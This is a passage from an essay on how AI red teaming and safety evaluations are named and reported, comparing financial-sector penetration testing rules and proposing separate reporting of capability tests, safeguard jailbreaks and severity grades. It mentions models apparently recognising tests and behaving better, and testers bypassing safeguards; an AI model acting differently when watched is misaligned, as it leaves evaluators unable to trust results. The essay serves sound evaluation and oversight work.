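Some governments have written the distinctions between tests into law. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to have a testing programme and lists about a dozen suitable methods, including vulnerability assessments and scans, source code reviews and penetration tests. All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year.

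DORA treats threat-led penetration testing separately. In these tests, a team uses intelligence about real attackers to imitate those most likely to target the firm being tested. The law's definition includes the words "red team", but only in brackets. The rules specify much of what a reader would otherwise have to guess about the test.

| | Rule for threat-led penetration tests |
|---|---|
| Which firms | Those that regulators select, based partly on their importance and risk |
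| How often | At least every three years, unless the regulator changes the interval |
| Which systems | Live systems that support several or all of the firm's critical or important functions |
| Which testers | Experts with suitable references and insurance, who hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct |
| In-house testers | Allowed with the regulator's approval, but outsiders must do every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders |

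After the test, the authorities give the firm an attestation that it followed the rules. The attestation doesn't certify that the firm is secure, though a bank's customers could easily think it does. The names can also confuse readers, because "penetration test" appears both in the list of ordinary methods and in the name of the advanced test. A bank that announces "penetration testing under DORA" could mean either.

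Britain has similar arrangements. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) describes a scheme, introduced in 2024, that extends threat-led penetration testing to more financial firms. Outside finance, the NCSC uses its CHECK scheme to approve the companies that carry out penetration tests for government departments and critical infrastructure. A buyer who asks for a CHECK test therefore knows something about the testers as well as the method.

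### How much of this applies to AI

Harbour's red team knew which records it had to reach and when it had copied them. Security testers usually have a defined target and a clear sign of success. AI testers often have neither, because people disagree about which answers are harmful and automated judges make mistakes.

The security vocabulary suits some AI tests better than others. If a prompt injection tells an AI agent to send out private data, testers can check whether the data left the system. Theft of a model's files is an ordinary security problem. A fixed benchmark of known jailbreaks resembles a vulnerability scan, because in both cases testers check the system against a list that goes out of date. For this reason, Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to update the scanner's database before every scan. A safeguard stress test is closer to a penetration test.

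Capability discovery has no good equivalent in security testing. Harbour's penetration testers try to find out what an outsider could do to the pharmacy, not how much harm the pharmacy could do if it set out to poison its customers. Biologists who question a model without safeguards about pathogens are asking the second kind of question, and a name borrowed from security hides that difference.

Repairs to AI models are also harder to confirm. Once Harbour updates its web server, a tester can repeat the attack and watch it fail. But after a developer retrains a model, a harmful prompt might fail 19 times and work on the 20th.

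In both security testing and AI, the results of a test can depend on whether its target knows about it. Scarfone and colleagues consider covert tests a better guide to everyday security because administrators who don't know about a test won't be unusually alert. In AI, the model itself may recognise a test and behave better, as METR suspected Claude Opus 4.6 did. Harbour could keep its exercise secret by telling only two directors, but AI testers have no equally simple way to keep a test secret from the model.

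In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that AI developers adopted the name but narrowed the practice to finding flaws in individual models. They want red teaming to cover the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, because a team that tests only a finished product misses the chance to question its design. The team would start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and when the system is retired, it would check what happens to stored data and whether users can move safely to a replacement.

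Suppose Harbour adds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Testers who look only at the model would try to make it recommend a dangerous dose. Testing the whole system would also mean checking whether the chatbot can reveal someone else's prescription and whether anyone at Harbour reads the complaints. Testers might also ask whether patients have stopped phoning the pharmacist about symptoms that need attention.

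Because that last problem has no attacker, others reply that AI needs a broader method than security can offer. Majumdar and colleagues accept much of this. They describe red teaming as collaborative and want lawyers, ethicists and specialists from each field where AI is used to take part. They also concede that security methods may not transfer well, because AI systems behave probabilistically and their effects depend on social conditions. CSET wanted AI red teaming to cover both security and safety, but only as one phase of a broader process.

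The case for broader testing is strong, but it doesn't justify calling all of it red teaming. If a discussion of whether to build a product counts as red teaming, a developer could say it had red-teamed a model after a single meeting. DORA requires a broad testing programme but names each part separately. AI regulators could copy that structure, but the content would be harder to copy. A bank can list its critical functions, and the law can then require tests of the systems that support them. No such list exists for a general-purpose model, so someone would first have to decide which harms to test for.

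## Proposed taxonomies and ways to report each test separately

The EU's resilience law can require a bank to run a particular test because the security industry had already named its tests. AI tests have several competing sets of names. Some sort tests by what the testers want to learn, and others by the testers' methods or what the testers can claim afterwards, so the same test can have several correct names.

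### What the proposals sort on

OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red teaming sorts red teaming by purpose and gives four reasons to bring in outsiders: to discover new risks, stress test safeguards, add specialist knowledge and get an independent assessment. The first two are close to capability discovery and safeguard stress tests. The other two are OpenAI's reasons for wanting outsiders on any kind of test.

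The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024, sorts tests by method and by objective. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and controlled trials. The objectives include measuring a model's "maximal" capability before the developer adds safeguards, what harm is still possible afterwards, and uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with, say, only a web search. Sorting by both is useful because one method can serve several objectives. A developer that wrote "red teaming, to measure capability" or "red teaming, to test safeguards" would clear up much of the confusion.

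The result of a capability test is a lower bound on what the model can do, although the Forum calls it an "upper bound". A reader who took the Forum's wording literally could treat a model's failure on a test as proof that it lacks the ability.

The textbook chapter *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025) sorts tests by whether they measure capability, propensity, or control. Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Control is whether the precautions around a model would hold even if the model worked against them.

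*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a glossary that separates benchmarks, which use fixed inputs, from red teaming, which adapts, and gives the limits of each. A high benchmark score doesn't mean people will do better work with the model. Red-teaming findings describe the worst cases, not what a typical user would see. Only a trial that randomly gives some people access to the AI can show the effects of that access. The glossary covers the method well but doesn't separate red teaming with safeguards on from red teaming with safeguards off.

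Another approach is to sort the claims that people make after a test. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* uses the example of a charity whose AI agent handles donor records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. The charity could claim that it saw no leak in those tests, that the agent passed the test suite, that the agent won't leak data in real use, or that the agent can't leak data. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. If a report states only that "the model was red-teamed", readers can assume any of the four.

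According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), red-teamers often sort their work by type of attack or harm. These lists help a team notice what it has left out, but a heading such as "biological weapons" doesn't show whether a test measured the model's capabilities or its safeguards. The paper also cites NIST's risk management framework and its companion profile for generative AI, but both are voluntary guidance and neither sets a pass-or-fail standard for red-teaming exercises.

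Feffer and colleagues propose questions rather than names, so a team can answer them whatever its company calls the exercise. Before the exercise, the team would state which version it is testing, which guardrails that version has, what the threat model is and how much risk it would accept. The next questions cover who takes part, what instructions and access they get, and whether their resources realistically match an adversary's. Afterwards, the team would record what the exercise cost, who can see the findings, why it is withholding any of them and who is responsible for the fixes.

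### Two tests that are hard to classify

Suppose a virologist gets past a finished chatbot's refusals, and the chatbot correctly explains why a dangerous experiment keeps failing. If nobody knew the model could do this, she has broken a safeguard and discovered a capability in the same conversation.

If a program attacks a chatbot thousands of times and grades every reply from low to critical, without anyone reading the replies, the test combines an automated attack with a severity rating.

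| Proposal | The virologist | The program |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's purposes | Fits three of the four | Doesn't fit well, since the purposes concern outside people |
| Frontier Model Forum | A safeguard evaluation, although the main finding is a capability | A benchmark or red teaming, with no category for severity |
| Glossary for randomised trials | Red teaming | A benchmark if the attacks are fixed, red teaming if they adapt |
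| Feffer's questions | The answers should reveal both findings | The answers should reveal the tool, but no question asks about a severity scale |
| Claims about the charity's agent | Two observations | Many observations, plus a judgement about each |

None of the proposals handles both cases well, because each assumes that an exercise has one main type. It is easier to classify each finding than the whole exercise. In the virologist's case, the developer could report that one expert got past the safeguards and how many hours it took, and report separately that the model can troubleshoot a particular kind of experiment. If an earlier test without safeguards had missed that ability, the developer should also correct the earlier result.

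Similarly, Anthropic's account of its 2023 biosecurity exercise, published by the Frontier Model Forum, reports that the model could produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level in some areas. The account doesn't give a figure for how hard the jailbreaks were. Staff had taught the experts to jailbreak the model, so such a figure would have revealed little about how hard it would be for an attacker without that training.

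For the program, a developer would need to report the attack's success rate and the grades separately, because either can be wrong while the other is right. The glossary's distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks would help classify the program, though the program might start from a fixed list and adapt only after a refusal.

An automated test of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much a reported result depends on the scale. Anthropic looked for signs that the model had recognised a test and let this affect a choice. A judge scored the strength of the evidence in each transcript from 1 to 10, and 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A stricter cutoff could lower the percentage without any change in the model, and the same would be true of a scale that graded severity. Anthropic published the scale and the cutoff, but cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should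 measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it gave little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers can therefore understand how Anthropic calculated the 43% without knowing how much to discount the other test results.

### Precise terms with two meanings

Replacing "red teaming" with a more technical term doesn't help if companies define the new term differently, as they already do with "safety evaluation". The Frontier Model Forum includes tests of the most dangerous things a model can do. Anthropic, a member of the Forum, wrote in November 2026 that a safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe the harm would be, "rather than measuring specific capabilities". A test of whether a model without safeguards can design a pathogen is therefore a safety evaluation under the Forum's definition but not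 under Anthropic's.

Anthropic's definition does cover harmless requests that could go badly, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Red teaming tends to miss these requests, which involve no adversary. In its guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, the company asks them to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to measure excessive refusal as well as harm, since a model that refused to answer anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

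Anthropic's own use of "red-teaming" also varies. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) listed "evaluating and red-teaming models" separately from testing safeguards. A month later, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* used "red-teaming" to mean testing safeguards. That month, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of building a method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find.

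The exact name hardly matters in the second use, because the update explains what the red-teaming was for. The system attacked the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and Anthropic compared its results with those from bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September.

### Two questions for any result

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a biochemist at CSET, recommends asking of any AI evaluation what the testers measured and what claims that supports, a habit from her time in graduate school. In her laboratory example, a treatment leaves cells with less of a certain protein. The experiment measured only the amount of protein, so it doesn't show that the treatment suppresses production, as the researchers may want to write. The cells could also be breaking the protein down faster.

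AI tests leave similar gaps. Many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome. A model that chooses correct answers on a multiple-choice test may likewise be unable to produce them unaided. Batalis also warns that spotting errors planted in a published laboratory protocol isn't the same as helping a user whose experiment has failed.

OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows how much a test's format can matter. On a virology test in which models picked one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder format in which models had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A report could describe either test as "We tested o3's knowledge of virology", but only the harder format showed that the newer model was better.

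### The STREAM reporting standard

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made that comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* by checking three developers' reports against a standard called STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

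The criteria cover which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active and how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. They also cover the grader's accuracy, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores, how well people do on the same test and what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. The criterion on safeguards matters partly because a developer can make a model seem less dangerous by publishing only its scores with safeguards on.

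Reed and colleagues examined the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19. It compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with human experts' scores. When the researchers added the experts' scores, Gemini did better than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, which is much more alarming than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini.

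Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so much of the necessary practice already existed somewhere in the industry. None met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what evidence would have overturned the report's conclusions. The developers wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so the results show their habits at the time rather than a refusal to follow the standard.

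STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks and explicitly leaves out red teaming. Most of its questions would suit red teaming too, but a version for red teaming would need more questions about the attackers, including their skills, hours spent and knowledge of the defences. Srivastava and colleagues report that researchers want standard manuals and open tools so that others can repeat and audit red-teaming tests.

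### How far outsiders can check a result

A detailed report can still be wrong, so some researchers want to grade reports by how far outsiders can check them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes four levels. The first is disclosure, in which researchers say what they did. At the second, they share their data and materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that the disclosures are complete and true. The fourth is repeatability, in which others rerun the analysis, try a different reasonable one, or repeat the study with new participants.

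The levels are for trials with human participants, but they could also apply to attacks on models. A developer might state how many attacks succeeded, share the transcripts, let an outsider check that none are missing, and finally have another team score them with a different judge. A new team could also attack the same version of the model from scratch. This would get harder over time, because developers replace and withdraw models.

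The fourth level is hard to meet even in established sciences. The guidelines cite a large study of social and behavioural research in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. Nobody has yet shown that following the framework leads to better studies.

An outside review can state its limits in a few lines. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) open *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by saying that their review is "relatively lightweight" and rests solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They disclose that Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it but removed nothing, and that they made minor changes after its comments without changing their conclusions. Readers can tell from this that METR, where the three work, reviewed an argument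 and did not test a model.

Such statements will matter more as evaluators gain access to information that the public can't see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. As Anthropic acknowledged in September, there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

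### The words in current law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document "adversarial testing", and its annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example. The accompanying code of practice lists red teaming as one evaluation method alongside benchmarks and studies of human uplift. That is clearer than Biden's executive order, which used "red teaming" for nearly every kind of test. But "adversarial testing" still names a method, which a developer could use with the model's safeguards on or off.

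California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they judge whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and how they use outsiders to assess how well their mitigations work. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. The law therefore separates capabilities from safeguards without naming either test, though a summary could still merge the results.

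New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The word "audit" could mislead people as easily as "red teaming". An auditor might confirm that a company carried out every test in its framework without checking whether the tests were any good, as happened with the alarms at the fictional Harbour Pharmacy.

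### One sentence rewritten as four statements

In this invented example, a company announces its new chatbot, Larch 2, with the sentence "Experts red-teamed the model and found no critical risks." A fuller account might read as follows.

1. In March, six biologists spent 240 hours in total questioning a test version of Larch 2 that had no filters or refusal training. They set it 30 tasks on growing and handling dangerous pathogens, in English and without extra tools. It completed 12, counting only answers that two other biologists judged usable. Nobody tested chemistry.
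2. In May, eight contractors with jailbreaking experience each spent 40 hours attacking the release version with all its safeguards on. They tried to get the 12 answers that the test version had given and succeeded with two, counting each answer once however many attempts it took. The company then blocked both methods, and each failed in 50 further tries. Nobody attacked the voice mode.
3. Also in May, a program made 100 attempts at each of 200 other harmful requests on the release version with all its safeguards on. A judge model flagged 90 of the 20,000 answers. Staff read those 90 and confirmed 60, which is 0.3% of attempts, spread over nine requests, or 4.5%. Nobody read the other 19,910 answers, and every request was in English.
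4. Before the fixes, four employees graded the 11 successful bypasses as low, medium, high or critical. "Critical" means that the answer gives a beginner everything needed to kill more than 100 people. They graded two high, four medium, five low and none critical, though one employee wanted to grade one of the high findings critical. They did not grade the 12 tasks that the test version completed.

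The company's sentence was arguably true, but its two halves refer to different groups of people. The experts were the biologists, who found that the model could help with dangerous work. The employees who found nothing critical graded only the bypasses. A reader of the original sentence would probably assume that the biologists had looked for critical risks and found none.

The fuller account also shows how strong each piece of evidence is. The 12 completed tasks are a minimum, since better tools might have raised the number. Fifty failed tries for each blocked method are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%, by the 3/*n* rule, and that limit applies only to repeating the same method. The 0.3% is another minimum, because the judge may have missed some successes. Readers can now judge whether 100 deaths is too high a threshold for "critical".

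### What separate reporting costs

The four statements take about 250 words, compared with nine for the original sentence. Few customers will read them, and they won't fit in a headline. The company could put a shorter version first: "Without its safeguards, Larch 2 can help with some dangerous biology. Testers got past the released version's safeguards for two such tasks, and both methods failed when they tried again. Employees rated none of the bypasses critical. Nobody tested chemistry or voice." That is still much longer than the original, but it would fit in an announcement.

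Two proposals with nearly the same name aim to make detailed results easier to read. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) sketches a format for concise summaries of evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a working tool that combines scattered information about models, benchmarks and results into one record, with one view for researchers and another for everyone else. The tool covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results, and has revealed systematic gaps in what developers report. But it deals mainly with benchmarks, which are easier to put into a database than the work of a small red team.

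Writing the reports also takes time. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers test and publish on tight commercial schedules. They supply a three-page template and argue that a common standard could save work because teams wouldn't have to decide each time what to include. Much of the information in the Larch 2 statements, such as dates, hours and versions, should already be in the company's records.

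Disclosure can also help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reports on biological tests could increase the risks they describe by drawing attention to ways of misusing AI. It suggests three tiers of disclosure, so that what a company shares with others doesn't automatically become public. Working jailbreaks clearly belong in a restricted tier, but the number of hours testers spent would rarely help an attacker.

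The list of untested areas is harder to report, because telling the public that nobody attacked the voice mode also tells attackers where to start. Ideally, the company would test the voice mode before release. Otherwise, it could disclose the gap only to an outside evaluator. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers give sensitive details in general to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in their reports. The public then has to trust the body's judgement, so the statement should at least name the category of information that is missing.

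Standards can also encourage companies to tick boxes. STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not whether the test was good, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a useless test. Scoring a report also takes judgement. In most cases, two of the researchers scored each test separately, and all three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Companies would probably score their own reports more generously.

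The hardest question to answer by rote is what result would have changed the company's decision. Feffer and colleagues recommend something similar, that teams set a threshold of acceptable risk before the exercise. Suppose the makers of Larch 2 had written in February that they would delay the release if the model completed ten of the 30 biology tasks. It completed 12, so they would have had to delay or explain publicly why they hadn't. A company can still set a threshold that it knows the model won't reach, but critics could object to the number before the results came in.

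Readers could also overtrust the new labels, as they do the old one. A company could advertise its model as "STREAM-compliant", and many readers would take that to mean the model is safe. The experiments on certification labels suggest that four careful statements might reassure even people who don't read them. A company can reduce this risk by not turning the statements into a badge or a score, and by putting the worst result in the first sentence.
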